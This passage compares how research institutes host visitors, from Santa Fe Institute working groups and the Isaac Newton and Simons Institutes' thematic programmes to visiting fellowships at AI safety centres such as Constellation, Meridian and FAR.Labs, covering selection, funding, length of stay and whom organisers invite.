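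Willcox's group followed up a workshop that the same grant had funded the previous autumn. Other organisers return to a subject after a year or so. Lynne Kiesling, an economist who studies electricity, joined the external faculty in 2023, ran a working group on governing the power grid in April 2025, and helped to organise a six-day one on the grid's technologies and institutions in February 2026, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Parallax* (2026). Between meetings the participants work by email and telephone from their own universities, which is why the Institute has called itself an "institute without walls".

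Some working groups lead to publications. The Santa Fe Institute's *In search of the optimal toolkit* mentions a 2024 group that prompted a paper arguing that microbiology should give young researchers more chances to learn methods from other fields. Like the mathematicians' testimonials, such announcements cover only successes.

### Economists meet physicists, 1987

The Institute's best-known early collaboration was between economists and physicists. It began with John Reed, the head of Citicorp, who gave the Institute some of its first money and hoped that its work might improve economists' understanding of the world economy. In 1987 prominent economists presented their research in Santa Fe to an audience that included physicists. Nobel laureates from both fields, including the physicist Philip Anderson and the economist Kenneth Arrow, took part in the Institute's early programmes.

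According to Dillon, the physicists responded to almost every talk with many questions. They thought the economists were too attached to mathematical models and to equilibrium, a state in which supply matches demand and nobody has a reason to act differently. The economists had to defend assumptions that their colleagues at home rarely questioned, and the physicists encountered problems they had never considered. The exchanges were painful at times, but both groups concluded that they could work together, and several joint projects followed in the late 1980s.

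Agent-based models became an important tool for this kind of work. In these models, a computer simulates many buyers, sellers or firms, each following its own rules, and the researcher observes the result of their combined behavior. An economist using an equilibrium model instead assumes that the market will settle, then calculates where.

Suppose 1,000 traders buy and sell a share they all know is worth $100. An equilibrium model puts the price at $100. In an agent-based model, half the traders might buy whenever the price rose the day before, while the rest buy below $100 and sell above it. If the price happens to rise to $101, the first half buy, which may push it to $103 or $104 before the others' selling brings it down. A small bubble forms even though every trader knows the share's true value. The weakness of such a model is that a modeler with enough freedom to choose the rules can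 produce almost any pattern.

The collaboration lasted, and by 2001 economic and social interactions were one of the Institute's five research areas. In August 2025 the Institute held a month-long working group on agent-based economics, the longest in its history according to its *Parallax* (2025). Doyne Farmer, a physicist who had been a professor at the Institute, organised it, and two private funders paid for it. Two dozen researchers, including economists, central bankers and physicists, came for two to four weeks each. The format was closer to a short thematic programme than to the usual three-day meeting.

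The meeting's purpose also shows how far the first one fell short. Farmer's group wanted to move agent-based models from the margins of economics to its centre, and the Institute acknowledges in *SFI welcomes Program Postdoctoral Fellow Shuhao Fu* that most economists had sidelined them. Dillon wrote in 2001 that the early collaborations had changed both how economists work and what careers physicists can have, but his evidence was one magazine article and one paper by Farmer. It's more plausible that the 1987 sessions started an approach that has lasted among a minority of economists. The sessions probably did lead to collaborations, since physicists and economists rarely go to the same conferences and had little other reason to spend days arguing with each other.

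### Do the disciplines mix?

Dillon's review was part of a study of interdisciplinary institutions by Project Zero, an education research group at Harvard. He and a colleague spent a week in Santa Fe in spring 2001 and interviewed seven researchers and five administrators for 90 minutes each. They found offices with large windows, doors that were nearly always open, and big common rooms where people met for tea. One of the Institute's few rules was that officemates had to work on different problems or at least be at different career stages. An administrator said that she and her officemate had learned so much by overhearing each other that they became more involved in a common project.

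The Institute looked for people with strong reputations in their own fields who also liked to argue and could listen. It generally did not invite, or did not invite back, researchers who preferred to work alone. Newman said he found collaborators by reading the main works in a narrow area of sociology until he knew enough to interest a sociologist, who could stop him from solving a problem that others had already solved.

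The exchange often went in one direction. Solé told the interviewers that physics helped him greatly with biology, but biology had hardly changed how he did physics. Crutchfield said biologists could be interested in his ideas until he wrote the equations on the board, and then "it's like I just left you behind". The archaeologist George Gumerman had complained more sharply in a letter to Gell-Mann, which the Institute printed in 1993 and Li Vigni quotes. After a joint workshop, he objected to the assumption that archaeologists would improve by learning about complexity from Santa Fe's experts, and wondered whether those experts had any interest in archaeologists' own ideas about it.

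Growth also made it harder for researchers to mix. Crutchfield counted about 50 researchers in residence and expected 70 or 80 that summer. He worried that he no longer knew everyone in the building.

These interviews explain how the Institute tried to bring people together, but they are weak evidence of how well it succeeded. Project Zero had picked the Institute as an outstanding example, and everyone interviewed belonged to it, so the interviews left out people who had not been invited back.

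Publications provide a separate check. *Community structure in social and biological networks* (Girvan and Newman, 2001) mapped who wrote papers with whom. Girvan and Newman both worked at the Institute, and Dillon interviewed Newman. The map included everyone in residence at any time in 1999 or 2000 and their co-authors, 271 scientists in total, and linked two people if they had written at least one paper together in those years. Each person had about five co-authors on average.

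To find groups in the network, they looked for the links between groups and removed them. They measured each link's betweenness, the number of shortest paths between pairs of people that run along it. If there are several equally short paths between two people, each counts as a fraction:

B(e) = Σ σₛₜ(e) / σₛₜ

Here σₛₜ is the number of shortest paths between people s and t, σₛₜ(e) is the number of those paths that use link e, and the sum covers every pair. The method removes the link with the highest score, recalculates the scores of the remaining links, and repeats until no links remain. The order in which the network splits shows its groups and their subgroups.

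For example, Ann, Ben and Cora have all written papers with one another, and so have Dev, Eli and Fay. The only paper that connects the two trios is by Cora and Dev. Nine pairs have one person from each trio, and the path between each pair must use the Cora–Dev link, so that link scores 9. The link between Ann and Cora scores 4, and the one between Ann and Ben scores 1. The method therefore removes the Cora–Dev link first, which separates the two trios. Girvan and Newman tested the method on friendships in a karate club whose 34 members had split after a dispute, and it put all but one of them on the correct side.

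At Santa Fe the largest connected part of the network contained 118 people, and the method divided it mainly by discipline. The largest group worked in statistical physics, another used mathematics to study ecology, and a third studied the structure of RNA. The exception was a loosely connected group whose members all used agent-based models but applied them to different subjects, some to economics and some to road traffic. Girvan and Newman thought that groups of this kind might be unique to interdisciplinary centres and a sign of truly interdisciplinary work.

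They had no ordinary university department or research centre to compare it with, so this remains a guess. The analysis of groups leaves out the other 153 scientists, because no chain of papers from those two years connected them to the main network. Co-authorship also misses advice, arguments and papers that took longer to write. Even so, the main divisions closely followed the disciplines, which would be unlikely if the lack of departments had removed the boundaries between disciplines.

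Gell-Mann had already noticed the problem by October 1997, when he discussed it with the physicist Geoffrey West in *Analytic work at Santa Fe. Integrative workshop*, an interview for the website Web of Stories. He said that the Institute had no departments and would never have any, but that it had developed groups with "different vocabularies and different notation and different leaders", which interacted far less than they should. The network from two or three years later fits his description well, including the part about leaders, since several subgroups in physics and RNA research each formed around one prominent person. Gell-Mann did not want to break the groups up, but he hoped that a workshop the next summer would get them to argue with one another, provided that the Institute handled it better than the previous one.

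## Thematic programmes: the Isaac Newton Institute (1992) and the Simons Institute (2012)

The Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge and the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley have few researchers of their own, so their subjects come from outside rather than from people on site, like Princeton's professors or Santa Fe's residents. A handful of researchers from different universities propose a topic, and a scientific committee chooses among the proposals. The successful proposers then invite the participants and plan the workshops, while the institute provides a building, staff and a budget.

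Other mathematics institutes work in much the same way. The Berkeley institute where Vaughan Jones talked to topologists is now called SLMath. According to its *Propose a program*, its committee considers proposals three times a year, and it usually runs two programmes at once, each with about forty mathematicians in residence.

### From proposal to programme

The Newton Institute has long had two proposal deadlines a year, 31 January and 31 July. Both dates appear in *The Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences call for proposals*, an old notice from the IMA, a British professional body, and the two calls that closed in 2024 kept them. Proposers can be of any nationality and work in any country, and the institute's *Call for Proposals* (2023) lists people early in their careers as eligible. The subject can be any branch of mathematics, or a field such as ecology or economics in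 which new mathematics plays a large part. Proposers choose a programme length of four weeks, four months or six months.

The deadline to propose a six-month programme, the Institute's "flagship" format, was 31 July 2023 for programmes that were to run in 2025 or 2026, according to CIM's *six-month INI research programme* (2023), a notice from a Portuguese mathematics centre. In its *Call for Proposals* (2024), the Isaac Newton Institute offers to "help nurture" proposals before submission "without prejudicing the final outcome", so advice from the staff doesn't guarantee acceptance.

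The Institute also consults referees, but the decision rests mainly with its Scientific Steering Committee, which meets twice a year. In July 2024 the committee had eleven members, including the Institute's director and the scientific director of a similar centre in Edinburgh. The others came from universities and institutes in Britain, Italy, Denmark, France and Austria.

According to the Isaac Newton Institute's *Annual Report 2023-2024*, the committee usually develops a successful proposal in discussion with the proposers, with the director as go-between, and may consider it at more than one meeting before recommending it. It could, for instance, ask a group of only theorists to add an experimentalist. If the revised proposal has to wait for the next meeting, it is delayed by about six months. A separate Management Committee, which controls the budget, advises the director on appointing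 the organisers.

The programme begins two or three years after the committee considers it. Participants need much of this time to arrange sabbaticals and find somebody to teach their courses, and organisers use it to raise extra money. But people's circumstances change while they wait. Charles Doering of the University of Michigan, an organiser of a programme on turbulence, died in May 2021, eight months before it began, and Jean-Luc Thiffeault of the University of Wisconsin took his place.

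The subject can also change while a programme is being planned. The Newton Institute held a six-month programme on the mathematics of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, from July to December 2021. On the usual schedule, the committee would have considered it in 2018 or 2019, before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. The delay probably did little harm, because the organisers had asked a broad question, why deep neural networks work, and nobody had answered it in the meantime. A programme about one kind of network might have been out of date before it opened.

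### Six months in Cambridge

David Abrahams, a former director, says in the Isaac Newton Institute's *Annual Report* that organisers set the scientific agenda, make sure the right people attend, and act as "social secretaries".

A programme on the mathematics of movement, from July to December 2023, shows what the agenda can look like. Its six organisers, who worked in Argentina, Britain, Israel and the United States, wanted to bring together people who study how animals move and people who study how cells move. Both groups use similar equations but had developed separate vocabularies and seldom exchanged methods.

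The organisers therefore began with a one-week summer school, where each group learned about the other's problems. Two weeks later, the biologist Iain Couzin lectured on the geometry of decision-making, just before a workshop on collective behaviour. A second workshop compared how animals and cells interact with their surroundings and one another. Academics and government health officials spent a day discussing models of epidemics. The last workshop was about movement that depends on the past, such as when an animal's next step depends on where it has been as well as where it is.

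One idea from the programme was to steer cancer cells with a robotic "leader cell", much as researchers have used robots to lead shoals of fish.

Most people who come for a workshop leave after a week, so between workshops a programme depends on its long-term participants, who stay for much or all of it. The programme on kinetic theory, which derives the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its particles, had about ten people who stayed from January to June 2022. Another twenty or so came for at least a month, and often two. Together they were enough to keep two weekly seminars going, one for junior speakers and one for senior speakers. Including other lectures, the programme had about 50 talks outside its four workshops, many followed by discussion over tea and cakes, according to the Isaac Newton Institute's *Annual Report 2021-2022*.

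In an open problem session, a speaker presents an unanswered question for people to work on together, whereas a seminar covers work already done. A programme on cluster algebras, a young branch of algebra with links to geometry and physics, held an open problem session every week in the autumn of 2021. Its organisers traced some of the programme's major collaborations to these sessions. The sessions depend on the quiet weeks, when people have time to try an idea and can report a week later that it failed. A three-day meeting is too short for this.

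The Newton Institute normally runs two programmes at once, as the Berkeley mathematicians did in Jones's time. In 2022, postdocs from the programmes on kinetic theory and turbulence ran a joint seminar, and some participants began collaborating across the two programmes. In the second half of 2023 the Institute ran three programmes at once, on movement, living matter and the modelling of materials. Its director, Ulrike Tillmann, wrote that people from communities that rarely meet had discovered they were working on similar mathematical questions.

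The Institute's building, which has 130 square metres of blackboard, helps visitors work together. When the Institute rented extra rooms at a nearby conference centre to catch up on programmes interrupted by the pandemic, visitors there missed having their own offices and blackboards to work at with colleagues. The building has no laboratories, but organisers can find them elsewhere. In 2015, participants in a programme on how cells move and change shape spent a week watching experiments in Aachen and Jülich, Germany. They found this extremely valuable, according to the Institute's *Annual Report 2015-16*.

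A four-week programme has to be simpler. The Newton Institute sponsored one on topology and algebra on the Isle of Skye. It began with two weeks of joint research and only a few talks, followed by a week-long workshop for early-career researchers and a week-long international conference. Starting with research suits people who arrive knowing what they want to work on. The movement programme started with teaching because its ecologists and cell biologists first had to learn about each other's work. The 92 participants on Skye stayed for an average of 12 days, so many of them cannot have been there for both the research and the conference.

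The pandemic also led to an unplanned test of a longer format when it interrupted a programme on groups, the algebra of symmetry. The programme ran from January to March 2020 and resumed from May to July 2022. Several of the best results that participants announced in the second half came from work they had done in the first half and in the two years between. Britta Späth, one of the organisers, announced that she had settled a case of McKay's conjecture, a problem that had been open for decades. Lucas Ruhstorfer, an early-career participant, presented proofs of cases of two other well-known conjectures.

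Mathematicians working on such problems would have made some progress in two years anyway, so the gap may have contributed little to it. But a return visit does let people finish what they started, as do the repeated meetings at the Palo Alto institute. The Newton Institute usually offers a smaller follow-on workshop, held at least a year after the programme. It has simplified the application for the original organisers, who mainly have to show that the workshop would add to what the programme achieved.

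### Who pays, and how long people stay

In the year to July 2024, 821 people took part in the Newton Institute's programmes and spent a total of 27,035 days there, an average of 33 days each. Its 2,326 workshop participants stayed less than five days on average.

Many more people take part in a programme than are in residence at any one time. The movement programme had 99 participants over its six months, and the one on living matter had 140. Their average stays were 42 and 35 days, so each programme had between 20 and 30 people in residence on an average day. This is close to the "about twenty" in the old IMA notice. The Isaac Newton Institute gives a maximum of 55 at any one time, not counting workshops.

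The Institute's core funding comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the British public funder for these subjects. Tillmann says the Institute could not employ its staff or house its long-term visitors without this grant, which she estimates attracts about the same amount again from other sources. Starting in 2021, an extra £10 million from the council raised the annual operating budget from £3 million to £5 million for five years. The University of Cambridge provides the building and contributed £540,000 towards running costs in 2023–24.

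John Toland, the Institute's director until 2016, reported that its public funding had gone from one research council to five during his time. He thought this had widened the range of subjects proposed, from pure set theory to statistics for business and medicine. The number of proposals also rose, and the Institute remodelled its building to make room for a third programme.

In 2023–24 the Isaac Newton Institute spent £2.9 million on travel and living costs for programmes and workshops, or roughly £75 per participant per day. That may cover a room and meals, but it does not replace a salary, so most visitors need an employer to keep paying them. Some also have to pay part of their own living costs, and the institute's *How to participate* warns that housing in Cambridge is very expensive.

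The Simons Foundation, a private American charity, pays for fellowships that help key people stay longer, which Tillmann calls a "most effective and welcome tool". The Isaac Newton Institute listed 50 Simons Fellows for its eight programmes in 2021–22, and nine of them were organisers. All four organisers of the cluster algebra programme had a fellowship. This is sensible, since an organiser who visits only for the workshops cannot do much as a social secretary, but it also means that part of the money for long stays goes to the people who decide on the other long stays.

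The foundation also pays for two schemes for younger researchers. INI-Simons Postdoctoral Fellows spend four to six months in a programme at the Newton Institute and the rest of a year in a British mathematics department. This gives them a salary and a place to work while they continue a collaboration after the programme ends. Seventeen people had held these fellowships by 2024. Ramanujan Fellowships bring early-career researchers from low- and middle-income countries to a programme for one to three months.

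### An audience for Andrew Wiles

The Newton Institute's most famous event took place in its first year. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles, a British mathematician at Princeton University, gave three lectures at a workshop in Cambridge, where he had studied for his doctorate. At the end of the last lecture, on 23 June, he announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, on which he had worked for about seven years, mostly in secret. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The organisers had brought together many of the people best able to follow the proof. The Institute gave Wiles this audience, but he had done the work in Princeton and did not begin a collaboration on it in Cambridge. The audience did not catch a serious gap in the argument, which a referee found later that year. Wiles repaired it in 1994 with Richard Taylor, a former student of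 his.

### A semester in Berkeley

The Simons Institute specialises in theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot do efficiently. It is named after the same foundation, which paid to set it up. Its standard programme lasts one university semester, about four months, and the institute normally runs two at a time.

Each programme starts with a week of tutorials, which the Institute calls a boot camp. Experts explain the main results and methods to beginners and people from neighbouring fields. Three or four workshops follow over the rest of the semester, each lasting about a week and bringing in dozens of short-term visitors. Between workshops, the long-term participants work in their offices, attend seminars and form reading groups. Many return for a reunion workshop, typically the following year.

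A programme with a boot camp and three workshops therefore has four busy weeks and about twelve quiet ones. The parallel programme has its own four or five busy weeks, usually at different times, so the building hosts a large meeting in about half the weeks of the semester. Participants can attend the other programme's talks or keep working in their offices.

The Simons Institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Fall 2026* (2025) lists "Spectral Theory Beyond Graphs" and "Pseudorandomness and High-dimensional Expanders" as the two programmes for autumn 2026. Their subjects overlap a good deal. An expander is a network that has few links but is hard to cut into separate pieces. Mathematicians measure this with the network's spectrum, a list of numbers calculated from its links. If every point has d links, the largest number is d, and the difference between d and the second-largest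 number, λ₂, shows how well connected the network is.

Suppose 100 people stand in a ring and each can talk only to their two neighbours. The difference is then about 0.004, and a rumour needs 50 steps to reach the far side. If each person instead has three contacts chosen at random, the difference is typically about 0.2, and the rumour usually reaches everybody in fewer than ten steps. As their titles suggest, both programmes extend these ideas beyond ordinary networks. Participants in one can probably follow many of the other's seminars, which would be much harder if the Institute had paired expanders with, say, the economics of auctions.

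Each programme has 60 to 70 long-term participants, according to secondary accounts. The organisers invite many of them, but the Institute also advertises two ways to apply. Junior researchers can apply for Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships, which bring them to at least one semester-long programme. Researchers who are active in the field and past their postdoctoral years can apply to be long-term visitors.

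Both kinds of applicant have the same deadline, about nine months before the semester begins. It was 15 November 2025 for autumn 2026 and 1 April 2026 for spring 2027, the latter according to the Simons Institute's *Simons-Berkeley Research Fellowships for Spring 2027* (2026).

The Simons Institute is also trying programmes of other lengths. In *Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing is accepting new proposals*, its associate director, Kannan (2026), invites proposals for semesters, full years and shorter summer groups. For the first time, researchers can also propose a short intensive programme during an ordinary semester. Kannan encourages proposers to ask the leadership for a first opinion on the topic before the deadline, much as the Newton Institute does.

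### Speed, size and young people

The Simons Institute can start a programme sooner after the proposal deadline than the Newton Institute can. It asked for proposals by 15 June 2026 for programmes starting as early as autumn 2027, about fourteen months later. In the Newton Institute's 2023 round, the shortest possible wait was seventeen months, from the end of July 2023 to January 2025, and two to three years is usual. The Simons Institute has also held events on AI safety, where a shorter wait matters more than in the theory of finite groups because the systems under study may change completely in three years.

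Senior people often make commitments more than a year ahead, so a programme that starts fourteen months after the proposal deadline will miss some of them. A shorter wait also leaves a committee less time to send a proposal back for improvement. The Newton Institute blames its slowness partly on lack of space. It wants to build an extension, estimated to cost £18.3 million, so that it can regularly host three programmes at once and respond more quickly to new research.

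The Simons Institute is probably the larger of the two, but the usual figures measure different things. Its figure of 60 to 70 is the number of long-term participants in one programme over a semester, including some who come for only part of it. The Newton Institute's maximum of 55 is the number of people present at one time across all its programmes. The movement programme had 99 participants, more than a Simons programme, but only 20 to 30 of them were there on a typical day.

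In 2021–22, at least 33% of the Newton Institute's programme participants and at least 44% of its workshop participants were early in their careers, which includes research students and people within eight years of a doctorate. These figures are minimums because the Institute did not know everyone's career stage. Workshops are easier for students to attend because they last a week and most take direct applications.

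The Simons Institute's fellowships give junior researchers a way into a programme that doesn't depend on the organisers thinking of them. A recent PhD graduate in Warsaw or Bangalore can see the call, apply by the deadline and compete with other junior applicants without knowing an organiser. Newton's postdoctoral fellowships do the same on a smaller scale, with about six a year.

### Do organisers invite their friends?

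An organiser with money for thirty long stays will naturally start with people whose work they know, many of them friends, former students or co-authors. Critics of thematic programmes say this is unfair to researchers the organiser doesn't know, and that the institute pays for papers its visitors would have written anyway.

Organisers have considerable power at the Newton Institute. The institute invites researchers for long stays on the organisers' recommendation, and it advises anyone who wants a long stay to write to them first. Most of the money and space is allocated well before the programme starts. The rest goes to visits of a few days to a couple of months, and the organisers decide who gets a daily allowance. Researchers who hear about the programme late, or who are reluctant to write to strangers, are at a disadvantage.

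Some evidence suggests that invitations do follow the organisers' contacts. The Isaac Newton Institute published the share of British-based participants for each of five programmes in 2015–16, along with the names of the organisers and where they worked:

| Programme | Organisers based in the UK | Participants from the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, twistors and amplitudes | 3 of 3 | 57% |
| Stochastic systems in biology | 2 of 4 | 39% |
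| Cell shape and movement | 1 of 4 | 35% |
| Moduli spaces | 2 of 4 | 32% |
| The higher infinite | 1 of 3 | 17% |

The only programme with an entirely British-based team had by far the most British-based participants. But five programmes are too few to prove much, and there are other explanations. British researchers may be strong in that subject, and people are more willing to cross an ocean for a long programme than a short one.

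Collaborations within a programme can also centre on its organisers. The turbulence programme's report to the Isaac Newton Institute gives three examples of new joint work, on the atmosphere, on ocean circulation, and on the disturbances that swarming birds, fish or bacteria cause. Each involved at least one organiser, and the third was between two, Rahul Pandit and John Gibbon, who did not need the programme to introduce them because they had prepared it together. Organisers write these reports, so they may have picked the examples they knew best.

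A good defence of the practice is that organisers know who is good at the subject and who is pleasant to work alongside for four months, and they can learn much less from a stranger's application. The objection also depends on all the organisers' friends knowing one another, which they may not if the organisers come from different fields.

Suppose four organisers each invite ten friends who all know one another but know nobody in the other three groups. The forty guests form 780 possible pairs, of which 600 are strangers, so more than three quarters of the pairs are new even though every organiser invited only friends. If the organisers all belonged to the same specialty and the forty guests already knew one another, no pairs would be new. A committee that wants new collaborations should give at least as much attention to the mix of organisers as to whom each of them invites. The movement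 programme, with its ecologists and cell biologists, is close to the first case.

The Newton Institute's committee and referees can check for this when they assess a proposal, but they belong to the same profession as the proposers and often know them. One member of the 2022 committee had helped organise the previous year's deep learning programme, though she may have joined after the committee approved it. ICMS, the centre in Edinburgh, has an explicit safeguard. Its *Assessment of proposals* asks committee members to step aside when a proposal comes from a friend, a departmental colleague, a recent collaborator or a recent student. The rule covers the choice of proposals but not the organisers' invitations, where it would exclude many of the people any specialist would want to attend.

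Both institutes instead add other ways to take part. At the Newton Institute, most events are open to anyone, many have an online audience, and separate funds help people with children or other caring duties and those from poorer countries. In 2023–24, its visitors also gave 104 talks at other British universities, where they met people who had not come to Cambridge. These measures widen access to talks and short visits much more than to the long stays that the organisers control.

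Even attempts to reach new people may depend on existing contacts. A 2024 programme in geometry held its opening school jointly with the University of Ibadan in Nigeria. Two mathematicians travelled there to teach, and students in each city watched some of the other's lectures by video. The organisers chose Ibadan because Praise Adeyemo, a mathematician there, was already in touch with several European geometers. The students he brought in were probably new to them, so a personal contact can also help include people who have none.

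Programme organisers are nearly all senior. The Newton Institute accepts proposals from early-career researchers, but they made up only 2% of its programme organisers in 2021–22, which was probably one person out of the 52 listed across eight programmes. Their share of workshop organisers was 45%. Running a workshop lets early-career researchers choose whom to invite for a week, and gives them some experience to cite if they later propose a whole programme.

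The Simons Institute's open calls go further, because they cover long stays for both junior and senior people. An applicant does not have to guess which organiser to write to or how early. The organisers probably still help decide who is accepted, since they are the obvious people to judge applications in their subject. But they have to compare people they know with candidates they had never heard of, which they need not do when they draw up a list of invitations.

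## Visiting programmes at AI safety research centres

AI safety centres have mostly operated without thematic programmes or outside organisers. Their staff choose the visitors, who either bring their own projects or join one of the centre's.

### How the visits began

In the summer of 2009 the Singularity Institute, a small Californian charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI, put up 15 people in a big house in Santa Clara. It then began accepting visitors on a rolling basis, according to its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, posted that December. The institute paid for room, board and, if necessary, the flight, but offered no stipend. By 2010 visits lasted from a week to three months, and applicants only had to email a CV and a few sentences about why they wanted to come. A software developer from Sweden had spent five weeks of holiday there, helping with papers and the website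 for the institute's annual conference. One reader of the call replied that a month without pay would be hard to manage.

The charity later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ran shorter, more organised events. In July 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, held a three-week summer programme for MIRI. CFAR would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) reports that the programme led to several hires. The 2016 version lasted two weeks and let staff and possible collaborators get to know each other by working on open problems. Just before that programme, MIRI and an Oxford institute held a three-week series of talks, workshops and open discussion days in Berkeley. They hoped to start collaborations between AI scientists from different backgrounds,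 who could attend as much of the series as they liked.

The Oxford partner was the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival. Academics could visit for anything from a few days to a year, but the institute told them in *Open Positions at FHI* to find a researcher who would be excited to host them. It also offered stays of three months or more for research on AI alignment, and summer fellowships of six to eight weeks. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that about 40 staff worked there just before the pandemic, and that visitors almost always occupied the main meeting rooms. He also recalls that he often failed to reach his office because someone drew him into a conversation. The university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024.

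Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) was founded in 2016. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) counts nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, about 30 doctoral students and postdocs, and many interns. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* describes internships of 12 to 16 weeks with a mentor, so the scheme is closer to a mentored fellowship than to a residency. CHAI's *Work With Us* also advertises a postdoctoral fellowship with considerable freedom to choose projects, but this is a job with a negotiated salary.

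### The Constellation Visiting Fellowship

Constellation is an independent research centre in Berkeley where people from dozens of AI safety organisations work. In October 2023 it announced a Visiting Researcher Program for around 20 people, to run from 8 January to 1 March 2024. Constellation would pay for their housing and travel while they continued their own research, exchanged ideas with leading researchers and looked for collaborators. About 20 other people, who needed more guidance, would start on the same day in a separate programme, the Astra Fellowship, which gave them an experienced advisor and a stipend.

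Constellation's first programme lasted less than eight weeks, which is enough time to find a collaborator but seldom enough to finish anything together. By 2025 Constellation had renamed the programme Visiting Fellows and lengthened stays to three to six months, with a new cohort each quarter. It kept these terms for 2026.

Applications for the autumn 2025 cohort closed on 13 June for a September start, and Constellation estimated that the form would take 20 to 45 minutes. Historians applying to Princeton have to plan eleven months ahead. A wait of under three months suits people at small nonprofits and companies, whose plans change quickly, but is awkward for professors who have already agreed to teach in the autumn.

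**Full-time work on AI safety.** Fellows must already work full-time on AI safety or something closely related. Constellation's focus areas also include governance, forecasting and the question of which beings deserve moral consideration. The rule exists mainly because Constellation doesn't supervise its fellows. Its 2025 call describes the ideal candidate as someone who has funding and either a mentor or enough experience to work mostly alone. The rule also gives fellows something in common with the people they meet at lunch. It excludes a physicist who wants to try the field before leaving physics, although Constellation's *Programs* lists short visits for experienced professionals from other industries.

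Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* provides travel, housing in Berkeley, and lunch and dinner every weekday, but no stipend. It covers the extra costs of living away from home and leaves the fellow's salary to whoever was already paying it. If Constellation instead paid visitors the $8,400 a month that its *Astra Fellowship* pays, twenty of them staying for six months would cost it about another $1 million. The disadvantage, which the Singularity Institute's reader pointed out in 2009, is that people without a salary may be unable to come. Constellation invites them to mention this when they apply, and may arrange a paid residency or help them find funding.

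Constellation expects fellows to be in the building at least three days a week on average, and nobody can take part remotely. It considers working in person alongside more than 100 researchers and experts one of the main benefits. Three is the smallest number of weekdays that guarantees an overlap between two people who each come in that often, though Constellation may not have chosen it for this reason. If each came in on two weekdays chosen at random, they would miss each other in 30% of weeks. Because the requirement is an average, a fellow can still go home for a week or attend a conference.

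Fellows choose their own hours and don't have to attend talks or any other activities. They already answer to an employer or a funder, and a full timetable would take time from the work they came to continue. But a shy or very busy fellow could spend six months in Berkeley and talk to hardly anyone.

Fellows who arrive in the same quarterly cohort are all new at the same time, so they have a reason to seek each other's company. Those who stay for six months are still there when the next cohort arrives and can tell the newcomers who works on what. Constellation prefers fellows to come for the whole period, but lets them arrive late or leave early if they are there for most of it.

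Constellation's visiting fellows can spend up to six months on the scheme in any two years. A fellow who is in Berkeley from January to June 2027 cannot return on the scheme until January 2029. One who stays for only three months can use the other three at any time, for example to finish a paper with someone from the first visit. This rule is much looser than the one for Princeton's historians. Constellation does not give a reason for the limit, but its 2025 call was for people who "haven't spent much time in our office before". The limit keeps places free for such people and prevents subsidised visits from becoming permanent. Established researchers can instead ask for ongoing access to the building.

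The 2024 fellows worked on very different things, and Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* gives five examples. Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer, studied how liability and insurance could encourage AI developers to behave responsibly. Alan Chan, a doctoral student from Quebec and a fellow at a governance institute, worked out what infrastructure society would need to trust AI agents. Alex Mallen, a staff member at the research group EleutherAI, looked for ways to get capable AI systems to reveal what they know when people can't fully check their answers. The other two were Jaime Sevilla, who directs a research institute on trends in AI, and Sarah Schwettmann, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at MIT.

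Constellation selects the visitors for this programme, and they choose their own subjects within its focus areas. Visitors also choose their subjects in most of Princeton's memberships. Constellation has no permanent faculty like Princeton's, and most of the people visitors work alongside are employed by other organisations that use the building.

Some visitors do not return to their home institutions. Mallen took a job at Redwood Research, a Berkeley AI safety organisation, and says that without the fellowship he probably would not have moved there, at least not within the year. Such moves may benefit the field, but an employer that keeps paying a visitor's salary during the visit risks losing the visitor.

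### Two smaller programmes

Meridian in Cambridge, England, and FAR.Labs in central Berkeley also let visitors choose their own subjects, but offer quite different terms. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, describes FAR.Labs, its shared office, in *Programs*. The details for Meridian are less certain because they come partly from *Visiting Researcher*, an AI-written summary on an effective altruism listings board.

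| Decision | Meridian | FAR.Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The visitor's choice within AI safety and governance | The visitor's choice within trustworthy and secure AI |
| Selection | By Meridian, from applicants at any career stage | By FAR.AI, from individuals and organisations that apply |
| Length | 3 to 12 months | Up to 4 weeks, or longer as a paying member |
| Money | Meridian provides a workspace and research management, and directs people who need funding to a separate scheme | FAR.AI hosts short visitors free of charge |
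| Lasting researchers | The wider AI safety community in Cambridge | Member organisations and independent researchers |
| After the visit | No stated limit on returning | A visitor can apply to become a member |

Meridian's programme began as a single week, from 6 to 12 April 2025, in which Meridian and Cambridge AI Safety Hub helped people turn their research ideas into proposals for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. The organisers had noticed that many people who complete a training course or mentored fellowship know the field well but don't manage to start their own full-time research.

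The programme now offers the longer stays, while Meridian runs a similar week called the Research Accelerator. *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, another AI-written listing, reports that participants get free travel, meals and accommodation, look for collaborators, and have others search their proposals for weaknesses. Meridian also offers them fiscal sponsorship, which means it can receive and administer a grant for someone without a university or charity to do so. It automatically considers them for a visit of three to twelve months.

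This solves part of the problem of unpaid visits. Someone without an employer could write a proposal during the week, win a grant, and live on it in Cambridge for a year. Two people who met at the accelerator could also apply to come together, so their collaboration would begin before the visit. But if the funder rejects a proposal, the applicants would still face an unpaid visit.

Visitors to Meridian get light research management. In AI safety programmes, a research manager typically meets a researcher regularly to discuss plans and obstacles, but doesn't choose the question or direct the work. Research management matters more in a twelve-month stay than in a four-week one, because a person working alone can waste half a year on a project that a colleague would have told them to drop. In 2025 Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which is part of Meridian, advertised for a manager to help run both the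 visiting programme and MARS, its mentored fellowship. The manager would know about many projects at once and could notice when two overlapped.

Meridian Cambridge's own advertisement, *Visiting Researcher*, claims that visitors report getting more done there in a few months than in a year of working independently. This may be true of some visitors, but the advertisement gives no figures, and the people most likely to report it are those who had found working alone difficult.

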